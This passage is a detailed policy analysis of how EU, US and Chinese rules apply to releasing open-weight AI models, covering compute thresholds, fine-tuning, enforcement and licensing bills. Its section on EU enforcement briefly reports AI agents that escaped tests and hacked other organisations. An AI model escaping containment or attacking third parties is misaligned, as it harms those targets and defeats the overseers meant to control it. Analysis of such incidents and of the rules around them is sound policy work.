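Article 5 originally banned eight practices, with effect from 2 February 2025. The banned practices include predicting from a personality profile alone that someone will commit a crime, building face databases by scraping pictures from the internet, and reading employees' emotions from their faces or voices. The 2026 amendments added two bans, on systems that make child abuse imagery and on systems that make non-consensual intimate images. Regulators can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its turnover for any of the ten practices, according to the online guide *EU AI Act prohibited practices*. Hacking and fraud are not on the list because ordinary criminal law already covers them.

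Article 2, as printed in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), applies the Act to any company that puts a system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, and to foreign companies whose systems produce output for use in the EU. Suppose a call centre in Lisbon sends recordings of its staff to a firm in Singapore, which runs an open-weight model on its own servers and returns a score for each employee's mood. Both companies are breaking the law, though a Portuguese regulator can collect a fine much more easily from the call centre.

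The Act does not apply to systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A European army can therefore fine-tune an open-weight model for its drones without having to comply with Article 5. The exclusion covers only the military system, so the company that released the underlying model to the public still has its duties as a developer.

Another exclusion covers AI systems released under free and open-source licences, but it does not extend to anything Article 5 prohibits, since a company could otherwise escape the ban by publishing its code. The exclusion is meant to spare people who share software a lot of paperwork, and a system that reads employees' emotions is just as intrusive if the employer downloaded it for free.

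The two newest bans partly settle how far a developer is responsible for altered copies. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a company is responsible for images it did not intend its system to make only if users can produce them "without requiring significant technical modification". A developer is therefore not responsible for everything that extensive retraining could achieve, but the text does not make clear whether a few hours of fine-tuning to remove the safeguards would count as significant modification.

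### What every publisher of a general-purpose model owes

The release duties depend partly on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* explains that a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. If a rented chip performs 400 trillion operations a second and costs $2 an hour, 10^23 FLOP costs about $140,000, which a well-funded university could afford.

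Under the Act, a model's provider is the company that develops it and puts it on the market. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 53*, gives providers four duties. They must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. If open-source providers also publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, they are exempt from the first two duties and do not need a representative in the EU.

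Providers covered by the exemption must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. *Recital 104*, available on artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains that this is because publishing a model's weights reveals little about that data.

Many open-weight models do not qualify as open-source. The licence must allow anyone to use, modify and distribute the model, and PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that charging for commercial use disqualifies a model. DeepSeek's R1 qualifies under the MIT License. Meta's Llama models probably do not, because their licences require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for separate permission. The guidelines allow proportionate safety terms, so a developer would not necessarily lose the exemption by forbidding dangerous uses.

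### Models with systemic risk

These exemptions do not apply to a model that poses systemic risk, which roughly means that it is among the most capable models and could cause serious harm across the EU. Article 51 presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the threshold for a general-purpose model. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that level, or of learning that it will, and can argue that the model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example because it scores highly on tests or has very many users.

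Article 55 requires the provider to test the model, including by attacking it, and to assess and reduce the systemic risks. The provider must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties apply even if the model is released under a free licence. According to the Act's recitals, early notice is especially valuable for planned open-source releases, because the rules may be harder to apply after release.

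But under the Act, a company that has done its tests and sent in its paperwork can publish the weights without waiting for the Commission's approval.

### What the Code of Practice asks

The Act states these duties briefly, so independent experts wrote a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to add detail. Its safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Before release, a company that has signed the chapter decides what level of risk it will accept. It then tests the model for four dangers: help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, help with hacking, loss of human control, and manipulation of people on a large scale. In most cases it must use outside evaluators. By the day of release, it normally sends its results to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

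Some of the Code's provisions matter particularly for open weights. Safeguards must withstand fine-tuning aimed at removing them, which is a demanding standard because removal is usually cheap. The Code also suggests releasing a model in stages and holding back the weights at first, much as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. A developer must protect the weights from theft until it publishes them.

After release, the company must watch for harm and report serious incidents, within two days if the model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. A company that has published weights depends on researchers, journalists and users to tell it what happened.

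Signing the Code makes it easier for a company to demonstrate compliance, but under the 2026 amendments, codes of practice have limited legal effect and create no presumption that a company has obeyed the law. The amendments otherwise left the duties on general-purpose models generally unchanged, according to CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026).

### When fine-tuning makes someone a provider

Someone who changes a model substantially can become the provider of a new one. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, this depends on whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The working test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. Freshfields explains that if the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the limit for a systemic-risk model is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3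 × 10^24.

If a developer trains a model with 100 billion weights on 50 trillion tokens, at roughly six operations per weight for each token, training takes 6 × 10^11 × 5 × 10^13, or 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The limit for a modifier is then a third of that, or 10^25 FLOP. A firm that fine-tunes the whole model on a billion tokens uses 6 × 10^20 FLOP, which is one fifty-thousandth of the original compute and costs about $830 on the rented chips described above. To become a provider, the firm would need to train on nearly 17 trillion tokens, which would cost about $14 million.

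Even then, the new provider's duties would be limited to its modification, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). The fraction applies only to modifications by someone other than the original developer. When the original developer fine-tunes its own model, the result counts as the same model, and the developer remains responsible for it.

The Commission set the limit high on purpose. A spokesperson told The Stack, in *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, that many European businesses adapt existing models and "should not be unduly burdened" after a small modification. A high limit is sensible for a hospital that teaches a model medical vocabulary, but it works badly for somebody who removes a model's safeguards and uploads the result. Removing safeguards can greatly increase the danger while using almost no compute.

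It is unclear whether the Commission could treat someone who strips a model's safeguards as a provider if they use less than a third of the original training compute. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describes a case-by-case assessment, in which using a third of the compute only creates a presumption that the modifier is a provider. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers "specifically when" they exceed a third. On that reading, a person who strips the safeguards with less compute has no duties under the rules for general-purpose models, and only the original developer had a duty to plan for the safeguards' removal.

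### Whether compute is the right measure

The 10^25 FLOP threshold has a similar weakness. DeepSeek reported training V3, the base model for R1, on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 37 billion of the model's weights for each token. That comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold. Meta used about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for the largest Llama 3.1 model, yet R1 comfortably beat it on most tests of mathematics and programming. The presumption therefore covers the Llama model but not the stronger R1. Developers also keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount of computing, so the threshold will miss a growing number of dangerous models unless the Commission lowers it.

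The Commission can lower the compute threshold without new legislation, and its power to designate individual models is meant to cover cases like R1. Compute also has an advantage for a release rule because developers can estimate it before training begins, whereas they can run a hacking test only once there is a model that could be stolen or published. The spokesperson called the similar compute test for general-purpose models fairly straightforward and expected companies to easily tell whether it applied to them. A good approach would be to use compute to decide which developers must test early, and the test results to decide their other duties. The Act allows this, but this approach works only if the Commission is willing to designate models below the threshold and does so before their weights are public.

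The thresholds burden small developers less than some of them feared. A university that spends $140,000 on training a model and releases it as open source has to produce a copyright policy and a summary of its training data. Neither requires a safety department, though both take some work, especially if nobody kept a good record of where the data came from.

### A Chinese model and a Dutch firm

Suppose a company in Hangzhou, with no office or property in the EU, trains the 100-billion-weight model described above and uploads it to Hugging Face under the MIT License. A software firm in Rotterdam downloads it, fine-tunes it on a billion tokens of customs documents and sells the result as an assistant for importers.

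The Hangzhou company is the model's provider. Free supply counts as placing a model on the EU market if it is part of a commercial activity, and the guidelines give a public download site as an example. Since the model is over the 10^25 FLOP threshold, the company must notify the Commission, appoint a representative in the EU, carry out all four ordinary duties and meet the extra duties for systemic risk.

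It could try to avoid all this by clearly excluding the EU in its licence. Under the guidelines, a European firm that built the model into a product anyway would become the model's provider. This would be absurd for the Rotterdam firm, which would have to assess the systemic risks of a model it could never have afforded to train. Meta's acceptable use policy for Llama 4 similarly withholds the rights to the multimodal models (those that handle images as well as text) from people and companies based in the EU. But it still lets Europeans use products that contain them, so it is doubtful that the exclusion is complete enough.

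If the licence does not exclude the EU, the Rotterdam firm has no duties under the model rules, because it used one fifty-thousandth of the original compute. It is still the provider of an AI system, so it must tell customers they are dealing with an AI, and it must not engage in the prohibited practices. It is also entitled to documentation from the developer in Hangzhou and can complain to the AI Office if it receives none.

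The Commission can fine the Hangzhou company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is €60 million if its turnover is €2 billion, and €15 million if its turnover is €200 million. Dutch regulators can fine the Rotterdam firm for faults in its own product, but a small firm's maximum is the lower of the two limits, so with a turnover of €10 million it risks at most €300,000 for failing to disclose the AI. The Hangzhou company's fine is much harder to collect. Courts in every member state must enforce it against property in the EU, but the company has none there, and Chinese courts do not have to help. Its representative could receive the Commission's letters but would not have to pay the fine.

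Italy has already met this problem under data protection law. In January 2025 its data protection authority asked DeepSeek how it handled Italians' personal data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and the DeepSeek app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. Italians could still download the weights of DeepSeek's R1 model.

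The Commission can also order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the Hangzhou company obeyed, it would delete its page on Hugging Face or block European visitors. The order would not bind anyone else. The Act defines importers and distributors of AI systems but has no equivalent for models, so a cloud company in Frankfurt that rents out access to the weights is not clearly covered. Regulators would need other laws to act against it or against Hugging Face, which has an office in Paris. The most promising is the Digital Services Act, under which hosts risk liability if they knowingly leave illegal content online. Berlin's data protection commissioner used that law in June 2025 to report the DeepSeek app to Apple and Google.

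The Rotterdam firm could probably keep its copy of the weights even after a recall. Article 3 defines a recall as returning a system to its provider or disabling it, and the Hangzhou company cannot retrieve or disable weights on someone else's computer. Dutch regulators could order the customs assistant off the market if it proved dangerous in itself, but they could not use that power against a hacker in Rotterdam who has the same weights and no product on the market.

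### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on model providers have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to enforce them only a year later. It can now demand documents, evaluate models, restrict their market access and impose fines, wherever the provider has its headquarters. Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that refusing a request for information is itself an offence. Models that were on the market before August 2025, including R1, have until August 2027 to comply.

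The first cases concern closed models. In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about AI agents that had escaped tests during the summer and hacked other organisations, including Hugging Face. In early December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. Nobody has reported a similar step against the provider of an open-weight model.

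The developers of the strongest open-weight models have also not signed the Code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French company Mistral, and lists xAI as having signed only the safety chapter. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai and Meta are not listed. Meta argued in 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Companies that have not signed must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that they do. It is hard to tell which Chinese developers have appointed a representative, because the Act does not require anyone to publish the names.

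The investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could still matter for open weights. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model is on the market, and Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers doubt it covers incidents during a company's internal tests. Bloomberg's sources thought the escapes might nevertheless count as a failure to assess risk. If the lawyers are right, the Commission may have little power to intervene before release, when an order about open weights would be most useful.

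## The United States, Kimi K3 and proposals to license release

The US government can forbid companies from sending technology abroad, and its use of that power in June 2026 made Anthropic withdraw two closed models. But American export rules exempt anything already public, including open weights, and aren't designed to keep foreign products out. When the Beijing company Moonshot published Kimi K3 in July, officials considered several other ways to restrict it, none of which would have affected a copy on somebody's own computer. Members of Congress have since proposed bills that would let the government block a dangerous model before its release.

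### Why published weights escaped export control

The Commerce Department's export regulations require a licence to send certain goods, software and technical knowledge to particular countries or people. They generally do not cover software that its owner has "published", meaning that the public can obtain it and is free to pass it on. Posting a file on an open website counts as publishing it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b clearly qualifies as published. Llama 2 probably does too, because Meta's licence restricts how people use the model but lets them redistribute it. The original LLaMA did not qualify when Meta offered it only to approved researchers.

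A dispute over encryption in the 1990s largely settled how the exemption applies to working software. At the time, the government treated strong encryption as a munition. When Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, the State Department told him he needed a licence. He sued in 1995, and in 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco ruled for him, two to one. It held that source code (the instructions a programmer writes) was speech and that the licensing system gave officials far too much discretion over it. The court then withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules on published encryption code in January 2000, before the rehearing. Bernstein's case ended in 2003 without a final ruling, so the panel's opinion does not bind any court.

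The encryption rules had also become hard to take seriously. Officials let an engineer export a printed book of encryption code but refused permission for a floppy disk containing the same code. In 1997, volunteers in Europe scanned roughly 6,000 pages of source code for PGP, an email encryption program, from books that had been legally exported from the United States. Printing and scanning a large language model would be impractical. At 3,000 characters a page, even a heavily compressed copy of Kimi K3 would fill more than 900 million pages.

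The Commerce Department can narrow the exemption. In 2020 it excluded files that a 3D printer or milling machine can use directly to make a gun, even if they are posted online. It could write a similar exception for weights, though it would have to defend the rule in court. The department could not recover copies already abroad under either exception.

The Biden administration decided against such an exception. Its AI Diffusion Rule of 13 January 2025 required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, an amount of computing that would cost about $140 million at the rental price used earlier. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the exemption for published weights left most open-source development outside the controls. The rule also exempted closed models weaker than the best published one. A strong Chinese release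 could therefore have loosened the controls on American weights, though it makes little sense to guard a model when anyone can download a better one. The Trump administration withdrew the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of it.

### The directive of June 2026

The 12 June directive to Anthropic was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model rather than to chips, according to Lawfare. Formally, as Khawam explains, the directive required a licence to export Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to foreigners. It could cover foreigners in the United States because export law has long treated giving them controlled technology as an export.

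It is less obvious that Anthropic was exporting anything. Its customers sent questions and received answers, and the weights stayed on the company's computers. The Commerce Department had advised since 2009 that selling computing power over the internet was not in itself an export. Anthropic could have challenged the directive on this ground, but it switched the models off first. Its headquarters, staff and most of its customers were in the United States, so it had good reason to comply before arguing. Fable was available again by July, when Hugging Face's staff tried to use it to investigate the break-in at their company.

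The day after the directive, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT License and advertised that customers anywhere could run it on their own hardware. The next day, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Lawfare presents the Z.ai release as the market's response to the directive. Companies prepare releases well in advance, so the directive probably didn't cause this one, but it gave Z.ai a strong selling point. A Brazilian firm that had built its business on Fable lost access overnight on Washington's orders, while a firm that had downloaded GLM-5.2 could keep using it whatever either government decided.

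### What officials could have done about Kimi K3

An export licence was the wrong tool for Kimi K3 because the model was coming into the United States. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* reports that some administration officials suggested they were about to restrict Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged "adversarial distillation". Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, and the officials complained that Chinese developers had done this with closed American models against the owners' wishes.

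The options included a trade blacklist, a security advisory, liability for hosts, and restrictions on suppliers and government purchases. Suppose an insurer in Denver downloaded Kimi K3 on the day of its release and runs it on its own machines to sort claims. Unless the insurer sells to the government, none of these measures would do much to make it stop using the model.

Adding Moonshot to the Commerce Department's Entity List, a trade blacklist, would mostly affect Moonshot itself. Companies need a licence to supply American technology to a listed firm, and the department usually refuses to grant one. Listing Moonshot could make it harder for the company to buy chips for its next model, but it would not forbid Americans to use the current one. The department listed Zhipu, now called Z.ai, in January 2025. Eighteen months later, Hugging Face, an American company, legally used Z.ai's GLM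 5.2 to investigate an attack on itself.

The Treasury could go further and forbid Americans to deal with Moonshot at all. But the main law behind such sanctions, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, does not let the president restrict "informational materials" from abroad. In 2020, two federal judges relied partly on this limit when they blocked parts of the first Trump administration's ban on TikTok. Moonshot's supporters would surely argue that a file of weights is informational material. If they lost, the government would still have to find out who had the file.

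A security advisory would not be legally binding, but it could still influence a bank or hospital, whose lawyers would have to explain why they had ignored it. It would be a sensible response to a specific flaw, such as a tendency to write insecure code. The insurer in Denver might read the advisory, test its copy of the model and keep using it.

Liability would give American hosts a strong reason to remove the model or watch its users more closely. Congress would probably need to legislate to create that liability, because Section 230, a 1996 law, shields websites from many claims over material that others post. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues for abandoning export controls that miss their aims and paying more attention to the firms that provide access to models, which it says are often best positioned to act. This is persuasive for models that people rent,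 since the host can see their requests. But the insurer needs nothing further from the host after downloading the model, and if American hosts removed it, others could still get a copy from ModelScope, Alibaba's site for sharing models.

The government also has power over its suppliers. Since 2020 it has generally refused to contract with companies that use certain equipment from Huawei and other Chinese manufacturers, even if they use it only for work unrelated to the contract. A similar rule on Kimi K3 would persuade many large firms to give up the model, but their compliance officers would first have to find it. A program that a contractor buys may contain a fine-tuned version under another name, and information about a model's origin is often lost when others reuse the model, as Jewitt and colleagues found with licences.

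The Commerce Department can also restrict foreign technology for private customers, under supply-chain rules based on the same emergency powers. In 2024 it banned the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software or providing updates in the United States, but it did not penalise people who kept using the software they already had. Antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates, whereas the insurer's copy of Kimi K3 would sort claims just as well after a year without them.

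### The change of course

Companies and other supporters of open models objected to the threatened restrictions, including in an industry letter, and the administration changed course. Their main argument, according to Tech Policy Press, was that open models increase competition and let businesses adapt AI to specialised work. Many of these supporters also save money by using models that others paid to train, which is a reason to check their claims. But Hugging Face's investigation had shown how useful a Chinese open model could be to an American company.

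Tech Policy Press agrees that a ban would be a terrible idea but thinks the campaign's argument went too far. It argues that open models, like closed ones, create foreseeable risks in ordinary use, so their developers should also have to reduce those risks to an acceptable level. Just Security, an American law and policy site, had already reached a similar position. It expected open models to spread despite export controls, and preferred to assess each model's risk and choose a suitable way to release it. Both arguments shift the focus from restricting Kimi K3 to regulating the decision to publish the next model.

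The administration had already moved in that direction for American developers. In early August it reportedly finished a "voluntary framework" for "covered frontier models" but did not publish it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. That is plausible, since the government had shown Anthropic in June what it could do to a company's main product. The text was still secret in October. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

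An unpublished framework is an especially poor release rule for open weights. A handful of large developers of closed models can ask officials what they want, but a university or start-up planning to publish a model may not know that the framework applies to it. Outsiders also cannot check whether officials treat an open release more strictly than a closed one. Moonshot also has much less to lose than Anthropic if it ignores what US officials want.

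### Three bills on release

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals in Congress, MONITOR, FRONTIER and SAFE AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of the most advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None had become law by early December. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes an earlier bill, proposed by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal in 2025. That bill would bar developers from deploying a covered model, including by open-source release, unless they had complied with a federal testing programme.

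Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR bill on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing system, in which developers need approval before releasing an advanced model and independent organisations test the models. They think it would in effect write the administration's current approach into law.

Requiring approval before release suits open-weight models well because the developer still has the only copies at that point. After release, a regulator could not revisit its approval if somebody defeated the safeguards, as it could with a closed model, so it would need to test the model with the safeguards removed before approving it.

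Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, seven weeks after it appeared as part of a 269-page draft, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, another LessWrong essay. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines "deploy" as making a model available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which plainly includes publishing weights. It lists "releasing a model weight" as an example of a substantial modification, so a company that has run a closed model for a year may have to assess and disclose the model's risks again before publishing its weights. Giving a model to outsiders mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment, which would allow a staged release.

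The main duties fall on developers who have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, earned over $50 million in the previous three years and spent at least $1 billion on AI. They must publish a plan for catastrophic risks, follow it and hire an auditor. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending must be assessed by a licensed outside organisation. Google is well above these thresholds. A person who strips the safeguards from a published model and uploads the result would normally be far below them, a gap that also exists in the EU's rules on fine-tuning.

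A model the size of Kimi K3 might also fall below the compute threshold. DeepSeek's V3 used 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token, or about 5.5%. If a model with 2.8 trillion weights used the same share, it would use about 154 billion. Training it on 50 trillion tokens would then take 6 × 1.54 × 10^11 × 5 × 10^13, or 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is less than half the threshold. Under the July text, the regulator could raise the threshold but not lower it. The EU's arrangement is better because the Commission can lower its threshold as training becomes more efficient.

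The July text also leaves unclear whether a developer can justify releasing a dangerous model because a similar one is already public. If an American developer finds that its new model gives useful help with a biological weapon, but a Chinese model that anyone can download does too, the developer could argue that its marginal risk, the harm its release adds to what people can already do, is close to zero. The bill excludes information that is publicly accessible from "a source other than a foundation model", so information in a textbook would be excluded, but information from a Chinese model apparently would not. Yet the same definition covers only weapons assistance "that is not publicly available", and the developer's lawyers would reply that the Chinese model had made it available. Congress ought to settle this, because otherwise developers could use each open release to justify the next.

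According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the bill would give rulemaking authority to a new Under Secretary for AI Security, and the Commerce Department could suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. That power would be much less useful for open-weight models than for closed ones, because people may already have downloaded the weights by the time a risk is imminent. Hashim and colleagues note that the bill sets no binding federal safety standards.

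The office of Rep. Sara Jacobs outlined **SAFE AI** on 19 November 2026 in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*. The proposal has one Republican and two Democratic sponsors, and Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The proposal also includes civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

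Testing before internal use could reveal a dangerous ability months before anyone has to decide whether to publish the weights. The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The developer of a closed model usually has logs of what happened. If a stranger has fine-tuned an open model, a court would need to decide whether the original developer is still liable for its actions. Strict liability could end open releases by any company with money to lose, but a lenient rule could let developers shift the blame to whoever last modified the model.

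Most of SAFE AI would not take effect for 18 months, though the Secretary would get the emergency power almost at once. That is a long delay for a release rule, because if open models keep trailing closed ones by four months, the average lag Epoch AI measured, they could by then match closed models that do not yet exist.

All three bills would leave stronger state laws in place, an approach the Jacobs statement describes as "a floor – not a ceiling". *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Senate draft from September would instead have overridden state AI laws, while imposing a duty of care on AI companies and letting Washington block models. The difference matters more for open weights because a company can switch off a closed service for customers in one state, but it cannot keep published weights out of that state. The strictest state could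 therefore decide what a developer publishes for the whole country, at least until somebody challenged its law in court.

### Foreign developers

FRONTIER's July text covers any entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", even one with no American office. A Chinese company that offered a large enough model to Americans would apparently have the same duties as OpenAI. MONITOR and SAFE AI would need similar language to legally cover Moonshot. In practice, Moonshot could ignore a fine as easily as the hypothetical developer in Hangzhou could ignore the European Commission, and American evaluators cannot work in its Beijing office without its agreement and probably the Chinese government's.

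A blocking order could still be useful if it bound American hosts, such as Hugging Face, as well as the developer, Moonshot. A host could remove Kimi K3 and stop running it for customers. An order to Moonshot alone would leave Hugging Face unsure whether it had to do anything.

Opponents of licensing have a serious argument that delaying American open models while Chinese ones arrive on schedule might change which models people use without changing what criminals can do. The argument is strongest when a comparable Chinese model is already public. It does not apply to an American model that is well ahead, since publishing that model would give everyone, including Chinese developers, abilities they did not have. A licensing system could account for this by comparing each model with those already available, provided the regulator also considered whether one more model would make misuse cheaper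 or easier.

### The free-speech objection

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech, and courts are especially suspicious of rules that make people get permission before they publish. If weights are speech, requiring a licence to publish them is such a rule. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections either way.

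Bernstein's case is the obvious precedent for treating weights as speech, and another appeals court agreed in 2000 that the Constitution protects source code. But the judges in Bernstein's case relied on the fact that programmers read source code to learn one another's ideas, and nobody reads weights that way. Defenders of open models can reply that researchers do study weights, using software, and that publishing them lets others check a scientific claim. This is a good argument for protecting some releases, but it is less clear that it protects the ability of the same weights to carry out a cyberattack.

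Courts have also upheld restrictions on software because of what it does. In 2001 the federal appeals court in New York accepted that a program for copying encrypted DVDs was partly speech, but upheld an order barring a website from posting it, because the order was aimed at the program's function. Similar reasoning could support a rule based on a model's measured hacking ability, but not a rule against models that express unwelcome political views. The comparison is limited because the New York case concerned one program that a judge had examined in a trial, while MONITOR would require developers to get permission for every advanced model, including harmless ones.

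Moonshot probably could not rely on the First Amendment, because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations abroad have no rights under it. Its American users might be able to, because in 1965 the court struck down a law that required people to return a card to the post office before they could receive communist propaganda from abroad. The insurer in Denver could cite that case against a ban on downloading Kimi K3, but it would have to persuade a judge that a tool for sorting claims deserves similar protection to a political magazine.

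Even if weights are speech, the government can sometimes stop publication to prevent grave harm. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped its case after a newspaper published similar information. A developer facing a similar order today would argue that comparable models were already online, so the government would have the best chance of winning when the model was clearly more capable than those already online.

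*Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship, is the best guide to designing a licensing system. The Supreme Court held that a censor who wanted to stop a film had to go to court promptly and prove that the law did not protect it. Any ban before the judge ruled had to be short. The export rules in Bernstein's case lacked these safeguards.

MONITOR would be the most exposed of the three bills if a developer had to wait indefinitely for approval. A bill drafted by Anthropic gave the government much less power to block a model, requiring it to prove to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that this might make it harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. The objection is especially strong for open weights, because if a developer may publish them while a judge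 takes six weeks to rule, the government would gain almost nothing by winning the case.

A short automatic delay would address much of the concern on both sides. The developer would submit test results, say, 30 days before publishing, and could publish after that if officials did nothing. If officials objected, they would have to ask a judge to extend the delay, and the judge would hear dangerous details in private. An honest developer would wait a month, which is tolerable for a model that took a year to build. The rule should apply only to models above a measured level of dangerous ability, or likely to reach it, because a student who publishes a translation model should not have to wait. A court might still reject the scheme, but it would be much easier to defend than an open-ended licence.

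### Controls that survive publication

Khawam argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. If so, hardware is the most promising one for a model as large as Kimi K3, because many groups would have to rent the chips to run it. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities and report those training powerful models. A similar rule for customers who rent enough chips to run the largest open models would give investigators a list of names, but it would cover a large number of legitimate businesses and miss anyone using a Chinese cloud.

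Controls can also slow the next model. On the day it withdrew the Diffusion Rule, the department warned that companies might need a licence to provide advanced chips if they knew the chips would be used to train models for Chinese military or weapons work. If distillation did help Moonshot, closed American developers are better placed than customs officers to prevent it. They can check who their customers are and look for accounts that collect answers in bulk, but neither these checks nor chip controls affect Kimi K3 as it stands.

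Under conditional market access, the US government could bar American hosts from offering an advanced open model commercially until someone had tested it and filed the results. Moonshot would not have to cooperate, because anyone can download the weights and test them. The Commerce Department's testing centre tested DeepSeek's models this way in 2025. The condition would give Chinese developers who wanted American customers a reason to test early, and hosts would have records of who used the model. It would not affect copies that users, such as an insurer or a criminal, run themselves.

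A safe harbour protects a company that takes specified precautions from liability for what others do. For a host, these precautions might include removing models whose safeguards people have deliberately stripped, keeping logs and responding quickly to complaints. For a developer, they might include testing a fine-tuned version before publication and leaving dangerous material out of the training data. Companies tend to like safe harbours because they know in advance what the law requires. But the list of precautions can become outdated while the protection remains, so a developer could satisfy every item and still publish a model that it knows to be dangerous. Congress could prevent this by denying protection to anyone with such knowledge and requiring the regulator to revise the list every year.

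## China's draft export controls and the registration of open releases

Unlike any American agency, the Chinese government could have ordered Moonshot not to publish Kimi K3. It allowed the release, but on 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on the most advanced Chinese AI. Under the draft, a company would need a licence to send a leading model's weights abroad, and officials would grant the licence automatically if the company was publishing the weights for everyone. Until the rules are final, companies must register certain transfers in advance.

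### The export catalogue

China keeps a catalogue of technologies whose export it controls. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), a translation by a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the catalogue has two parts. Companies may never export the technologies in the first part. Exports of those in the second are restricted, and in practice companies must apply to the commerce ministry for a licence.

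China has used additions to the catalogue strategically before. In August 2020, while the first Trump administration was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, China added the technology behind personalised recommendations, which gave Beijing a say in any sale. In July 2025 it added methods of making lithium-ion batteries. CSET takes this as a sign that China is confident it leads the world in these methods.

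*商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), Announcement No. 48 of China's commerce and science ministries, would add 40 technologies to the export control catalogue, 23 of them in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power. The ministries would ban the export of 14 and restrict the export of the other 26, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). They took comments until 15 November, and the additions are not binding until the ministries adopt a final version. The registration duty in the same announcement took effect immediately and lasts until the revised catalogue replaces it.

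### Which models and tools the draft covers

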